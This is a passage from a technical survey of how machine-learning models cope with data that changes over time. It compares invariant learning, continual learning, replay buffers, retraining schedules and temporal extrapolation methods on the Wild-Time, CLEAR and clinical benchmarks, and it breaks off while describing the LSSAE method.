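### Changing the windows and the amount of data

Yao and colleagues also compared the windowed methods with their plain versions. The windows helped in 13 of 18 comparisons. The average gain across all 18 was 0.7 points, which is less than the spread between runs on most tasks. The windows improved GroupDRO on all six tasks but made IRM worse on four. Plain IRM reached 71.7% on the headlines, higher than any method in the main comparison.

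A small benefit from windows makes sense if the years have random quirks. Let $\mu_t$ now be the mean feature vector of period $t$, and suppose all periods are the same size. The means of two neighbouring windows then differ by

$$\frac{\mu_{t+L}-\mu_t}{L}.$$

If the features drift by a constant amount $v$ per period, the numerator is $Lv$ and the difference is $v$, the same as between two neighbouring periods. The random variation in the two periods is also divided by $L$, so the window reduces the noise while keeping the trend.

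Shorter windows lowered accuracy on the portraits, by less than a point for CORAL-T, about a point for IRM-T and around four points for GroupDRO-T. They raised accuracy on the satellite images, by 3.5 points for IRM-T. Non-overlapping windows helped more on the satellite images, raising IRM-T from 45.0% to 49.7% and GroupDRO-T from 43.9% to 48.7%. This closed about half of each method's gap to ERM, but all three methods stayed more than four points below it. Yao and colleagues kept overlapping windows for the main comparison because they did better on most of the other tasks.

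Another experiment used 30% of the data from each period for training instead of 90%. On the portraits, ERM's accuracy fell only to 77.1%, but the three windowed methods fell to about 60%. Their accuracy on the training years varied by 12 to 20 points between runs, so some runs apparently failed to learn the task at all. On the satellite images, mixup kept its accuracy of about 54% and beat ERM by 3.1 points, the clearest gain for any of the five methods in this experiment. Mixup blends training examples, which may help more when there are fewer of them.

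The results on headlines from this experiment are unusable. Every method scored between 11% and 17%, even on the training years, and guessing at random among the 11 sections would give 9%. About 12,000 headlines should be plenty for a pretrained language model, so something probably went wrong in training.

### Weight averaging and self-supervised learning

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages a network's parameters from several points in one training run. The idea is that training moves around in a region of good solutions, and the average lies closer to its centre. SWA had the highest average accuracy of all 13 methods on the portraits, 84.3%, but its lead of 4.8 points over ERM has a standard error of about 4 points. On the other five tasks, it scored between 3.4 points worse and 0.6 points better than ERM.

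*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) re-tested the yearbook models that Yao and colleagues released, with three models per method, and SWA no longer led. SWA scored 79.8% and ERM 80.9%. CORAL, IRM, GroupDRO, SimCLR and SwAV all scored between 75% and 78%. The paper doesn't explain why these scores differ from the original ones.

Averaging models from different years is riskier than averaging within one run, because the older models pull the average towards the past. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, updated a model year by year on four of the *Wild-Time* datasets and compared the average of all the yearly models with the latest model. The averaged model was worse on all four, by 1.8 points on the headlines, 3.7 on the satellite images, 5.3 on the portraits and 6.2 on the paper titles.

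SimCLR and SwAV are self-supervised methods, which learn features from images without labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and blurring it, and trains the network to give both copies similar features while keeping different images apart. SwAV sorts the images into clusters and trains the network to put both copies of an image in the same cluster. A classifier then learns from the labelled images.

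Neither self-supervised method beat ERM, but the test put both at a disadvantage. Self-supervised learning is useful mainly because it can use large amounts of unlabelled data, whereas Yao and colleagues used only the labelled training images. They also split a fixed number of updates between learning features and learning the labels. On the portraits, both methods used 2,700 updates for features and only 300 for labels, while ERM used all 3,000 for labels.

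### Why invariance may not carry over to the future

A feature can be reliable in every training year and become unreliable afterwards. If nearly all boys had short hair from 1930 until the late 1960s, short hair predicted "boy" in almost every training window. Hairstyles changed after the cut-off, so nothing in the training data would lead IRM to drop the feature. Yao and colleagues point out more generally that an invariance may hold only within a certain span of time, so a model would also need to learn when to replace it.

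GroupDRO has a similar limit, which follows from its formula. The loss in the worst domain equals the loss on the worst mixture of domains:

$$\max_d R_d(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_d q_d R_d(\theta),$$

where the shares $q_d$ are not negative and add up to one. GroupDRO therefore protects against any change in the proportions of the training domains. This is useful if the test data contains the same groups of patients or users in different numbers. But portraits from the 1980s aren't a mixture of portraits from earlier decades, and the formula gives no protection against new hairstyles. GroupDRO may even move the model away from the future, because the period with the highest loss can be an old one.

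Overlapping windows also make the domains more alike than hospitals would be, because the overlap partly averages away the differences the methods are supposed to learn from. For the paper titles, the formula gives seven windows, and 15 of the 21 pairs share at least one year. The problem is smaller for the portraits, where only about a fifth of the pairs overlap.

Even when a method finds stable features, they may be too weak to be useful. Suppose a model can predict a student's sex from hair with 95% accuracy in the training years and 85% a decade later, and from face shape with 75% accuracy in both periods. Face shape is the stable feature, but a model that uses hair is more accurate in both periods. A portrait of 32 by 32 grey pixels may contain little evidence of sex besides hair, clothes and smiles.

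Changes in label frequencies cause a further problem for CORAL. If a feature is 1 for every computer-science title and 0 for all others, its mean is the share of computer-science titles. When that share rises from 20% in one window to 40% in another, CORAL penalises the difference, even though the feature identifies the subject perfectly. The network can lower the penalty by separating the subjects less well. This could explain some of CORAL-T's loss on the paper titles, which have 172 categories whose shares all change. It matters much less for the portraits, where the shares of boys and girls hardly change.

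### Did the methods get a fair test?

The *Wild-Time* results may understate what these methods can do. Yao and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on held-out examples from the training years. A stronger penalty usually reduces accuracy on those years in return for robustness later, so this procedure favours weak penalties even when stronger ones would help. The search also seems to have been limited. IRM has a penalty strength of 1.0 on all six tasks, and CORAL has a "default" of 0.9 on four of them.

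The appendix also lists a learning rate of 0.1 for the three windowed methods on the portraits, a hundred times the general setting for that task. This is probably a misprint, because the methods would be unlikely to reach their 96% to 98% accuracy on the training years with steps that large.

Training was also short. On the satellite images, 3,000 updates amount to two and a half passes through the training set, and the low accuracy of IRM-T and GroupDRO-T on the training years suggests that longer training would have helped them. But training on the portraits made more than six passes, and all three windowed methods were accurate on the training years without a clear gain on the later ones.

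*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022), a clinical study, avoids some of these problems. It used records from the same hospital as *Wild-Time*, with one intensive-care stay per patient. Four hours after admission, the models predicted death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, sepsis, and the need for invasive ventilation. The training data covered 2008 to 2016 in three blocks, which served as the domains, and the test data covered 2017 to 2019. Guo and colleagues chose the settings on held-out patients from 2014 to 2016, the training block closest to the test period, and trained 20 networks for each combination of method and task.

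Guo and colleagues tested CORAL, IRM, GroupDRO and two other methods that make domains look alike, maximum mean discrepancy and adversarial learning. Maximum mean discrepancy reduces the distance between the distributions of the model's predictions in different domains. Adversarial learning trains a second network to guess the domain from the model's features, and trains the model to make this impossible. None of the five methods was more robust than ERM overall. Some models did significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but the differences were small, ranging from −0.003 to 0.050 in AUC according to the abstract. Given the paper's conclusion, a positive number probably means that ERM did better.

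The search for settings mostly chose penalties too weak to affect training much. Guo and colleagues then tried stronger ones, which didn't help either. This weakens the argument that the methods in *Wild-Time* would have worked with better tuning, though a method has few differences to learn from when there are only three blocks.

Newer data helped more than any of the methods. Adding patients from 2011–2016 to those from 2008–2010 raised ERM's AUC on the last block by up to 4.9 points, and training on the last block itself raised it by as much as a further 7.1 points. For sepsis, the task with the largest shift, Guo and colleagues illustrated the results with a group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis. ERM trained on 2008–2016 would raise 29 false alarms and miss three cases, adversarial learning would raise 28 and miss three, and ERM trained on patients from the test years would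 raise 23 and miss four.

The largest drop in AUC that Guo and colleagues found between the first block and the last was 9 points, for sepsis, while the AUC for predicting mortality in *Wild-Time* fell by 18 points. Their models also used laboratory results, prescriptions and bedside measurements, which don't depend on the diagnosis codes. This fits the explanation that the switch to new codes caused much of the loss in *Wild-Time*. Guo and colleagues suggest trying models pretrained on large datasets next, and *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* applies this approach to health records.

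### Later re-tests

Madaan and colleagues tested GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL with streaming evaluation and five runs per method. Their ERM model trained on all the data up to each period. It beat all three methods on all four datasets:

| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.1 (0.9) | 69.4 (0.8) | 42.8 (0.3) | 32.8 (0.4) |
| GroupDRO | 86.4 (1.2) | 67.6 (0.6) | 40.6 (0.4) | 30.8 (0.4) |
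| IRM | 90.2 (1.2) | 68.3 (0.6) | 39.4 (0.4) | 30.5 (0.5) |
| CORAL | 88.6 (1.2) | 68.7 (0.6) | 41.7 (0.0) | 31.8 (0.4) |

Two of IRM's results are doubtful because its averages, worst-period scores and standard deviations on the portraits and the paper titles are identical to those of A-GEM, a continual-learning method. One set is probably a copying error. ERM still wins the other ten comparisons. GroupDRO's loss on the satellite images is only 2 points here, which suggests that its 10-point loss in the fixed split came largely from the details of that experiment.

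*Tracking Adaptation Time* also includes CORAL, which had lower average accuracy than ERM on later years, with 87.5% against 91.8% on the portraits and 24.8% against 25.7% on the satellite images. CORAL's lowest Temporal Adaptation Score on the portraits was better than ERM's, 82.5% against 73.1%. But CORAL's reference models were weaker, and its lowest accuracy on later years was 61.3%, nine points below ERM's.

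The re-test of the released yearbook models also tried a simpler use of dates. It kept each network's features, retrained only the final layer, and gave each training year a weight. For the year $k$ steps before the test period, with $K$ training years in total, the weight is

$$\beta_k = \frac{a_1}{K} + a_2\,\mathbf{1}[k=1] + a_3\,\frac{\rho^{\,k-1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\rho^{\,j-1}}, \qquad a_1+a_2+a_3=1.$$

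The first term weights all years equally, the second adds weight to the latest year, and the third gives older years less weight, at a rate set by $\rho$. Cross-validation on the training data selects the four parameters.

With this step, ERM rose from 80.9% to 84.0%, CORAL from 75.8% to 81.3% and IRM from 78.0% to 80.2%, while GroupDRO stayed at about 76%. ERM therefore kept its lead over the methods that use domains. The published table does not include results for a final layer retrained without date weights, so some of the gains may come from the retraining itself.

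*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* also offers a theoretical reason why ERM is hard to beat. It models the change from one period to the next as random. When each period has few examples, sampling error matters more than the shift, and it is best to weight all the data equally, as ERM does. When the shift matters more, it is best to give recent data more weight. Neither approach involves finding features that stay the same in every period.

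### Using unlabelled data from the test period

Except in some of the clinical experiments, all the methods so far learn only from the past. Guo and colleagues also gave CORAL, maximum mean discrepancy and adversarial learning unlabelled data from between 100 and 1,500 patients from 2017 to 2019, so that they could match the features of old and new patients. This didn't make them more robust than ERM, and the number of patients made no meaningful difference. Because these methods had examples from the future, the problem can't be only that the future lies outside the range of past domains. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which such matching failed when the outcome became more or less common, or when its relation to the features changed. In their data, the share of long stays rose from 30% in the first block to 35% in the last.

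Test-time adaptation adjusts the model while it is in use, with only the unlabelled inputs it receives. Tent, a common method, changes the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, to make its predictions on each new batch more confident. Research in this area often relies on artificial changes. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), for example, uses images with added noise or blur, drawings and other renderings of familiar objects, and birds on misleading backgrounds, but no data split by date. Its tests include streams in which the label frequencies change, which also happens over time. The *Wild-Time* portraits would suit a test on real change over time, since they come in yearly batches and the small network used with them already has the normalisation layers that Tent adjusts.

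## Does updating the model as new data arrives help?

New labelled data usually helps, but methods designed for learning from a sequence of data add little to ordinary further training. On *CLEAR*, Lin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network. When they trained it only on the first labelled bucket, it averaged 86.7% on the nine later buckets. When they kept training it on each new bucket, it averaged 91.1% on the bucket that came next. Training on all the old photographs as well also gave 91.1%.

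Continual learning aims for good performance on both past and future periods. Yao and colleagues point out that most continual-learning methods were designed to preserve performance on past periods, while *Wild-Time* measures performance on future ones.

Staying accurate on old data can conflict with doing well on new data. A portrait classifier that keeps treating long hair as a sign of a girl stays accurate on photos from the 1950s but makes more mistakes on those from the 1970s. Cai and colleagues observed a similar conflict between learning quickly from new data and retaining old information on CLOC, their stream of 39 million photographs. But if the periods have a lot in common, old examples serve as more training data, and preserving what the model learned from them can also help it on future data.

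### How the methods work

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to update a model. Training for period $t$ starts from the previous model's weights, $\theta_{t-1}$, and uses only the new period's data. This method has no mechanism to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from earlier periods.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before:

$$\min_\theta \; R_t(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k F_k \,(\theta_k - \theta_{t-1,k})^2,$$

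where $R_t$ is the average loss on period $t$ and $F_k$ measures how sensitive the old model's predictions are to weight $k$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and two weights both move by 0.5. If $F$ is 4 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.0125, so training mostly changes the second.

Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but measures each weight's importance during training. It adds up how much the weight's changes reduced the loss, then divides this by the square of the weight's total change.

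Learning without Forgetting (LwF) limits changes to the model's outputs instead of its weights. The old model makes predictions for the new period's examples, and the new model is trained to match the true labels while staying close to those predictions. This method, called distillation, requires no stored data.

Experience replay keeps a buffer of old examples and mixes them into each training batch. Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) also has a buffer, but uses it only to check each update. It computes the gradient $g$ on new examples and the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ on stored ones. A training step moves the weights against the gradient, so if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions ($g \cdot g_{\text{ref}} < 0$), a step that helps with the new data would hurt on the old. A-GEM then removes the conflicting part:

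$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

For example, if $g = (2,-1)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0,1)$, the corrected gradient is $(2,0)$.

GDumb is deliberately crude. It stores a balanced sample of past data and trains a new model from scratch on that sample alone whenever one is needed.

### Results on Wild-Time

The fixed split does not test updating in the usual sense, because no model gets any data from after the cut-off. The incremental methods go through the training years in order, while ERM mixes them. The table shows the average scores on the later periods, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets.

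| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | Readmission | Mortality (AUC) | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 (6.2) | 54.1 (0.3) | 61.3 (3.5) | 72.9 (9.0) | 70.4 (1.2) | 45.9 (1.0) |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 (1.5) | 44.2 (0.6) | 62.2 (3.7) | 63.4 (1.9) | 69.6 (0.1) | 50.3 (0.4) |
| EWC | 80.1 (0.2) | 44.0 (0.7) | 66.4 (0.1) | 62.1 (1.5) | 69.4 (1.0) | 50.4 (0.1) |
| SI | 78.7 (3.8) | 44.3 (1.0) | 62.6 (3.3) | 61.8 (0.6) | 70.5 (0.3) | 50.2 (0.4) |
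| A-GEM | 81.0 (1.4) | 44.1 (0.7) | 64.0 (0.1) | 61.8 (0.3) | 70.2 (0.5) | 50.3 (0.4) |

The four methods beat ERM in 12 of the 24 comparisons, but the only clear and meaningful gain is on the paper titles. Fine-tuning gained 4.4 points there with DistilBERT, about seven times the standard error of the difference. It gained 3.5 points with BERT and 4.5 with ALBERT.

EWC beat ERM by 5.1 points on readmission in later years, but it was already 4.8 points better on held-out patients from the training years. Its accuracy therefore fell almost as much over time, by 11.4 points against ERM's 11.7. In the worse test block, EWC scored 64.7%, below the 69.7% that a rule could get by always giving the more common answer.

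On mortality, all four methods did about 10 points worse than ERM. The hospital's change of medical codes probably affects every score on this task, and ERM's results vary so much between runs that the gap is only about twice its standard error.

All four incremental methods beat every invariant method on two tasks. On the paper titles, all four scored above 50%, while LISA, the best of the invariant methods, scored 47.8%. On readmission, the lowest of the four scored 62.2% and the best invariant method 58.8%. The scores of the two groups overlap on the satellite images and headlines. Yao and colleagues write that the incremental methods did worse than invariant learning on every task except the portraits, but their results clearly support this only for mortality.

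In the streaming evaluation, where models receive new data each period, Yao and colleagues report that invariant learning did better than continual learning on three of the six tasks, but not on the satellite images, headlines or paper titles. The invariant methods had an advantage because they could use all the past data, while A-GEM had a buffer of 1,000 examples and the other three continual learning methods stored none.

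### The method or the order of the data?

On the paper titles, the gain over ERM apparently does not come from preventing forgetting. Plain fine-tuning scored 50.3% on titles from later years, and the three methods that add protection against forgetting scored between 50.2% and 50.4%. The protection also barely helped on held-out titles from the training years, where all four methods scored between 51.3% and 51.6%, against 53.8% for ERM. Compared with ERM, training in date order therefore lowered accuracy by about 2 points on the training years and raised it by more than 4 on later years.

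This is what one would expect if the latest training data has the most influence on the final model. Yao and colleagues also attribute it to incremental training biasing the model towards the last few periods. This explanation doesn't require the incremental methods to train on a larger share of recent titles than ERM does. About 12% of the titles that ERM draws come from 2016, the last training year. If the incremental methods divided their 6,000 updates equally among the ten training years, only 10% of their titles came from 2016, but they saw those titles last. Training ERM on only the last two or three years would show how much of the gain can come from choosing recent data alone, but the published comparison has no such model.

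The protection against forgetting may also have been too weak to matter. The penalty strength was 0.1 for SI on every task and 0.5 for EWC on every task except mortality, and Yao and colleagues describe these as defaults. When they reduced the training data to 30% of each period, SI had exactly the same means and standard deviations as fine-tuning on both hospital tasks. Unless this is a copying error, SI's penalty had no visible effect there. A-GEM's buffer could hold fewer than one in a thousand of the training titles. *Wild-Time* therefore shows that these methods don't help at the settings tested, but not that protection against forgetting is useless in general.

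Training in date order hurt performance on the satellite images. Fine-tuning scored 10 points below ERM on the later years, but it was also 10 points worse on the training years, so it had learned the task less well overall. This could be because the updates were divided equally among the years. In that case, the years 2002 to 2009 would receive 73% of the updates despite containing only 26% of the training images, leaving about 270 updates for each of the three large years that follow. With 64 images per update, the model would not get through the 21,404 images from 2012 even once. Fine-tuning also trailed ERM by about 7 points with two other image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, so the gap doesn't depend on one architecture.

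Training on one period at a time can also do no better than guessing when each period has little data. With 30% of the portraits, the four incremental methods scored between 47% and 52% on the later years, while ERM scored 77%. ERM can combine portraits from all 41 training years, about 120 a year on average, whereas an incremental method has to learn from one year's portraits at a time.

### Results on CLEAR

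*CLEAR* tests updating directly, because each model receives a new bucket of labelled photographs before the next test. The table shows Lin and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 networks without pretraining. Accuracy on the next bucket comes from the streaming protocol. The other two columns come from the random split, so they can be compared with each other but not with next-bucket accuracy.

| Method | Next bucket | Own bucket | Older buckets |
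|---|---|---|---|
| LwF | 78.8 | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| Experience replay | 78.1 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| A-GEM | 77.4 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning, favouring recent images | 77.2 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| EWC | 77.1 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
| SI | 76.9 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| Fine-tuning, uniform buffer | 71.6 | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| GDumb | 67.4 | 66.0 | 68.9 |

Most of the networks forgot very little. Fine-tuning that favours recent images was as accurate on older buckets as on the current one, even without any protection against forgetting. Cameras and buses in 2008 look enough like those in 2012 that training on images from one year also helps with the other. EWC and SI therefore had little forgetting to prevent, and neither did better on the next bucket than this version of fine-tuning.

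LwF and experience replay did help, by 1.6 and 0.9 points on the next bucket and by about 4 points on older ones. Both give the network information from earlier photographs, LwF through the old model's predictions and replay through the photographs themselves. This is valuable when each bucket has only 3,300 labelled images. Lin and colleagues also trained one ResNet-18 on 70% of the images from all ten buckets together, and it reached 81.1% on the rest. On this dataset, information from earlier buckets probably improves results on later ones mainly because it increases the amount of training data.

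GDumb did worst by far. Lin and colleagues attribute this to training from scratch, which discards what earlier networks learned. Fine-tuning with a uniform buffer, which kept the old weights and also trained on a store of 3,300 images, scored about 4 points higher. This gap is only a rough estimate of the benefit of keeping the weights, because the two methods also select images differently.

### Which images to keep

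Reservoir sampling is a standard way to fill a buffer that is too small for all the data. Let $k$ be the size of the buffer and $i$ the number of images seen so far. Once the buffer is full, each new image enters with probability $k/i$ and replaces a random stored one, so every image seen so far has the same chance of being in the buffer. Lin and colleagues change the probability to

$$\min\left(1,\; \alpha \cdot \frac{k}{i}\right),$$

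where an $\alpha$ above 1 favours recent images. They apply the rule one bucket at a time, with $i$ counting the whole of the new bucket.

For example, let both the buffer and each bucket hold 3,300 images. When the fourth bucket arrives, $i$ is 13,200 and $k/i$ is one quarter. With $\alpha = 1$, 825 new images enter, and the buffer ends up with 825 from each bucket. With $\alpha = 2$, half of the new images enter. The table shows the expected contents of the buffer at this point. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier, which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on fixed pretrained features, performs on the next bucket, averaged over all buckets.

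| $\alpha$ | Bucket 1 | Bucket 2 | Bucket 3 | Bucket 4 | Accuracy on next bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 825 | 825 | 825 | 89.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 550 | 1,100 | 1,650 | 90.3% |
| $0.75\, i/k$ | 52 | 155 | 619 | 2,475 | 90.8% |
| $i/k$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,300 | 91.1% |

In the last two rows, $\alpha$ grows with the number of images seen, so the share of new images that enter the buffer stays at 75% or 100%. At 100%, the buffer contains only the newest bucket, and the method becomes plain fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues note that Cai and colleagues also used a buffer that discards the oldest images first.

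Lin and colleagues conclude that a limited buffer should favour recent images. That is good advice for *CLEAR*, partly because it also gives the model more different images to learn from. Only a quarter of a uniform buffer is new at the fourth bucket and a ninth at the ninth, so the model trains on many of the same images repeatedly. Over nine buckets, about 9,300 different images pass through the uniform buffer, compared with 29,700 for a buffer that always takes the newest bucket.

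Discarding old images raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on older buckets by 5.8 points, about as much as on the next bucket (5.6 points). This suggests that something other than recency matters a lot, because if recency were the whole explanation, accuracy on the older buckets should have fallen.

Training from scratch on the buffer each time removes this advantage, because every classifier then learns from exactly one buffer of images. Lin and colleagues report this comparison for the fixed pretrained features. Storing only the newest bucket instead of a uniform sample raised accuracy on the next bucket from 87.6% to 88.9% under the streaming protocol, but by only 0.1 points under the random split. Accuracy on older buckets fell by 0.9 points. Recent images therefore help with future data at the expense of past data, but the effect is small. Training from scratch on all past data, with no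 buffer limit, was better still, at 90.6% under the streaming protocol.

### When does old data help?

In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that a continual learner should try to match a model trained on all past data. They compare two extremes, training jointly on all the data so far and resetting the network at the start of each period to train only on the new data. Both get the same number of updates. The score is accuracy on the current period, averaged over all of training, so a slow start lowers it.

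On *CLEAR*, joint training averaged 68.1% accuracy with 3,000 updates per period, and restarting averaged 46.5%. With 12,000 updates, the averages were 73.2% and 64.1%. By the end of these longer runs, the two models were equally accurate on the current period, so the remaining gap came entirely from the time the restarted model needed to catch up. Old photographs helped the joint model learn faster but did not measurably change its final accuracy. These scores are on held-out photographs from the current period, so they show how quickly a model learns that period but not how well it does on later ones, which a user deploying it would need to know.

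Old data can also do lasting harm. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, joint training averaged 43% and restarting 47%. Lanzillotta and colleagues call the difference in error between the two models after full training "instability", $\bar{\mathcal{I}}$. It is positive if joint training ends up worse. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the total excess error that a model accumulates before it reaches its final level. Joint training then loses its advantage when a period lasts longer than

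$$N_{\max} = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{restart}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{joint}}}{\bar{\mathcal{I}}}$$

updates. Suppose the restarted model accumulates an excess error of 300 and the joint model 60, and the joint model's final error rate is 2 points higher. The break-even point is 240 / 0.02 = 12,000 updates. On *CLEAR*, instability is close to zero, so there is no sign of a point at which keeping old data becomes a mistake.

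Between the extremes, a model can train on a window of the last $W$ periods. Lanzillotta and colleagues derive the best window for three kinds of change, assuming a simple quadratic loss. If the best model moves around within a bounded region, training on all periods is best. If it moves steadily in one direction, training on only the newest period is best. If it follows a random walk, an intermediate window is best. In their simulations of the random walk, the best window was 173 periods when each period allowed a single update, 17 with ten updates, two with 100, and one with 1,000.

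A simple average illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a quantity takes a random step with variance $s^2$ each period, and every period gives one noisy measurement of it with variance $v$. The average of the last $W$ measurements predicts the next value with an expected squared error of

$$\frac{v}{W} + s^2\,\frac{(W+1)(2W+1)}{6W}.$$

A longer window reduces the first term, which is noise, but increases the second, which is the error from outdated measurements. With $s^2 = 1$ and $v = 9$, the best window is five periods, with an error of 4, compared with 10 for one period and 4.75 for ten. If each period has nine times as much data, $v$ falls to 1 and the best window is two periods.

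The amount of data per period could therefore explain some of the differences in *Wild-Time*. Every year of the arXiv dataset has more than 50,000 training titles, enough for a model to rely mostly on recent ones. The portrait dataset has only a few hundred images a year, and date order brought no clear gain there. But nobody has varied the window and the amount of data separately on these datasets, and the simulations use far simpler models than the benchmark's networks.

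### When to retrain

Holzinger and Colletti distinguish a model's robustness before any update from when to retrain it, how much data to use and what the gain in accuracy is worth. Their matrices measure only robustness before an update. They mention Modyn, a system for continual training, whose developers also found that accuracy on the yearbook portraits declines as the gap between training and test years grows. To set a retraining schedule, one mainly needs to know how fast accuracy declines.

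If accuracy falls by $d$ points per period, replacing the model every $m$ periods instead of every period lowers average accuracy by $d(m-1)/2$ points. With the pretrained features on *CLEAR*, accuracy fell by about 0.9 points per bucket. Replacing the classifier every three buckets, or roughly every two and a half years, would lower average accuracy by 0.9 points. Never replacing it over nine buckets would lower it by 3.6 points by this formula, and Lin and colleagues measured a loss of 4.4.

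Retraining costs money too, mostly for new labels. Let $c$ be the cost of one retraining, expressed in points of accuracy over one period. The total cost per period is $c/m + d(m-1)/2$, which is lowest at

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{d}}.$$

If one retraining is as undesirable as losing 8 points of accuracy for one bucket, the best interval between retrainings on *CLEAR* is about four buckets, or a little over three years. If accuracy fell four times as fast, the best interval would be half as long.

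Retraining on a fixed schedule works only if accuracy declines steadily. The hospital's switch to new diagnosis codes would have made even a recently trained model nearly useless within months. Monitoring accuracy and retraining when it falls would handle such a break better, but only if the true labels arrive quickly. A hospital knows within 15 days of discharge whether a patient has been readmitted, but labeling the land use in a satellite image may require a human annotator.

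## Can a model learn the direction of change and extrapolate it?

Even a newly updated model has to work on data that arrives after the update. Nasery, Thakur and colleagues (2021), in *Training for the Future*, give the example of an organisation that retrains its model every 48 hours. It uses each version only for the next 48 hours, so the best model for the training period isn't quite the one it needs. If the data has changed in a regular way over past periods, the organisation could extrapolate that change and prepare a model for the next period before seeing any data from it. Temporal domain generalization aims to do this.

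### A rotating boundary

Suppose the inputs are points spread evenly over a disc, and a straight line through the centre separates the two labels. The line turns by 10° each period, from 0° in period 1 to 40° in period 5, and a model has to predict the labels in period 6. A classifier whose line is off by $d$ degrees mislabels two opposite wedges of the disc, which together contain $d/180$ of the points.

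ERM pools all five periods and puts the line at 20°, the middle of the five angles. The latest model puts it at 40°, and extrapolation puts it at 50°. The table shows each classifier's error in period 6 if the rotation continues, stops or reverses.

| Rotation in period 6 | True angle | Pooled (20°) | Latest (40°) | Extrapolated (50°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | 50° | 16.7% | 5.6% | 0% |
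| Stops | 40° | 11.1% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Reverses | 30° | 5.6% | 5.6% | 11.1% |

Extrapolation is the best choice if the rotation continues and the worst if it reverses. Both the possible gain and the possible loss grow for periods further ahead. In period 10, the latest model is wrong on 27.8% of the points whether the line has kept turning or has turned back. The extrapolated model is wrong on none of them if the line has kept turning and on 55.6% if it has turned back.

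A learner also has to estimate the angles from limited data. Let each estimate have an independent error with variance $v$, and let the line turn by $\omega$ per period. Using the latest estimate as the forecast of the next angle gives an expected squared error of $\omega^2 + v$. Adding the last estimated change, which gives the forecast $2\hat a_5 - \hat a_4$, removes the $\omega^2$ but has an expected squared error of $4v + v = 5v$, so it is better only if the line turns by more than twice the standard error of an estimate. Fitting a straight line to all five estimates lowers the error to $1.1v$, but this requires a steady rotation over all five periods.

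### Following the change with unlabelled data

Gradual domain adaptation is a different and easier problem, because the model receives unlabelled data from the later periods, including the test period. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) study a simple method, gradual self-training, in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. A classifier learns from labelled examples in the first period and then predicts labels for the second. Kumar and colleagues discard the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and train on the rest. The resulting classifier predicts labels for the third period, and so on up to the test period. If the data change little from one period to the next, most predictions are right, even when the original classifier would fail on the final period.

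Self-training follows the change instead of forecasting it, so a reversal does it no particular harm. But it works only if the boundary's new position can be inferred from the inputs. That isn't possible in the example above, because the points cover the disc evenly in every period, whatever the boundary's angle. Self-training needs something like an empty gap between the two classes that turns with the boundary.

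Gradual self-training also needs regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its data. Without it, the classifier can fit the labels it predicted by making the same predictions as before. "Soft" labels, which record the classifier's confidence instead of a definite answer, cause a similar problem. On rotating digits, gradual self-training reached 83.8% accuracy with regularization and definite labels, 45.8% without regularization and 44.1% with soft labels.

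### Forecasting without any data from the test period

Nasery and colleagues give the date to the network as an input. Their network $F_\theta(x,t)$ also has activation functions, the simple operations between its layers, whose thresholds and slopes change with $t$. This lets the decision boundary move, but a flexible network can fit each training year separately and do anything afterwards. Nasery and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss, which they call gradient interpolation (GI):

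$$\ell\big(y, F_\theta(x,t)\big) + \lambda \max_{|\delta| < \Delta} \ell\left(y,\; F_\theta(x,t-\delta) + \delta\,\frac{\partial F_\theta(x,t-\delta)}{\partial t}\right).$$

The second term takes the network's output for a nearby date, extends it in a straight line to the true date, and penalises the result if it gives the wrong label. Suppose a positive score means "boy", and a long-haired boy from 1970 gets a score of −1.0 when the date is set to 1968. If the score rises by 0.6 per year, the line reaches 0.2 in 1970, which is correct. If the score doesn't change with the date, it stays at −1.0 and the loss is high. Training searches within a window $\Delta$ for the $\delta$ with the highest loss. It begins with ERM on all periods and then applies the full loss to the last two.

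An artificial example shows why giving a network the date is not enough for it to extrapolate. One feature agrees with the label 60% of the time in period 0 and 10 points more often in each later period. Another always agrees 60% of the time, and each of the rest agrees 99% of the time in one period and 50% in all others. Nasery and colleagues gave a network the dates and trained it by ERM on periods 0 to 2. Its accuracy was 99% on those periods but fell to 49.5% in period 3, because it had relied on features that each predicted the label well in only one period. Training with GI raised accuracy in period 3 to 70.9%, well above chance but below the 90% that the steadily improving feature alone would have given.

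Qin, Wang and Li (2022), in *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, describe the drift with latent variables, quantities that a model infers because it can't observe them. Their method, LSSAE, has three:

- $z^c$ is what stays the same about an image, such as which digit it shows.
- $z^w_t$ is how images look in period $t$, such as their rotation.
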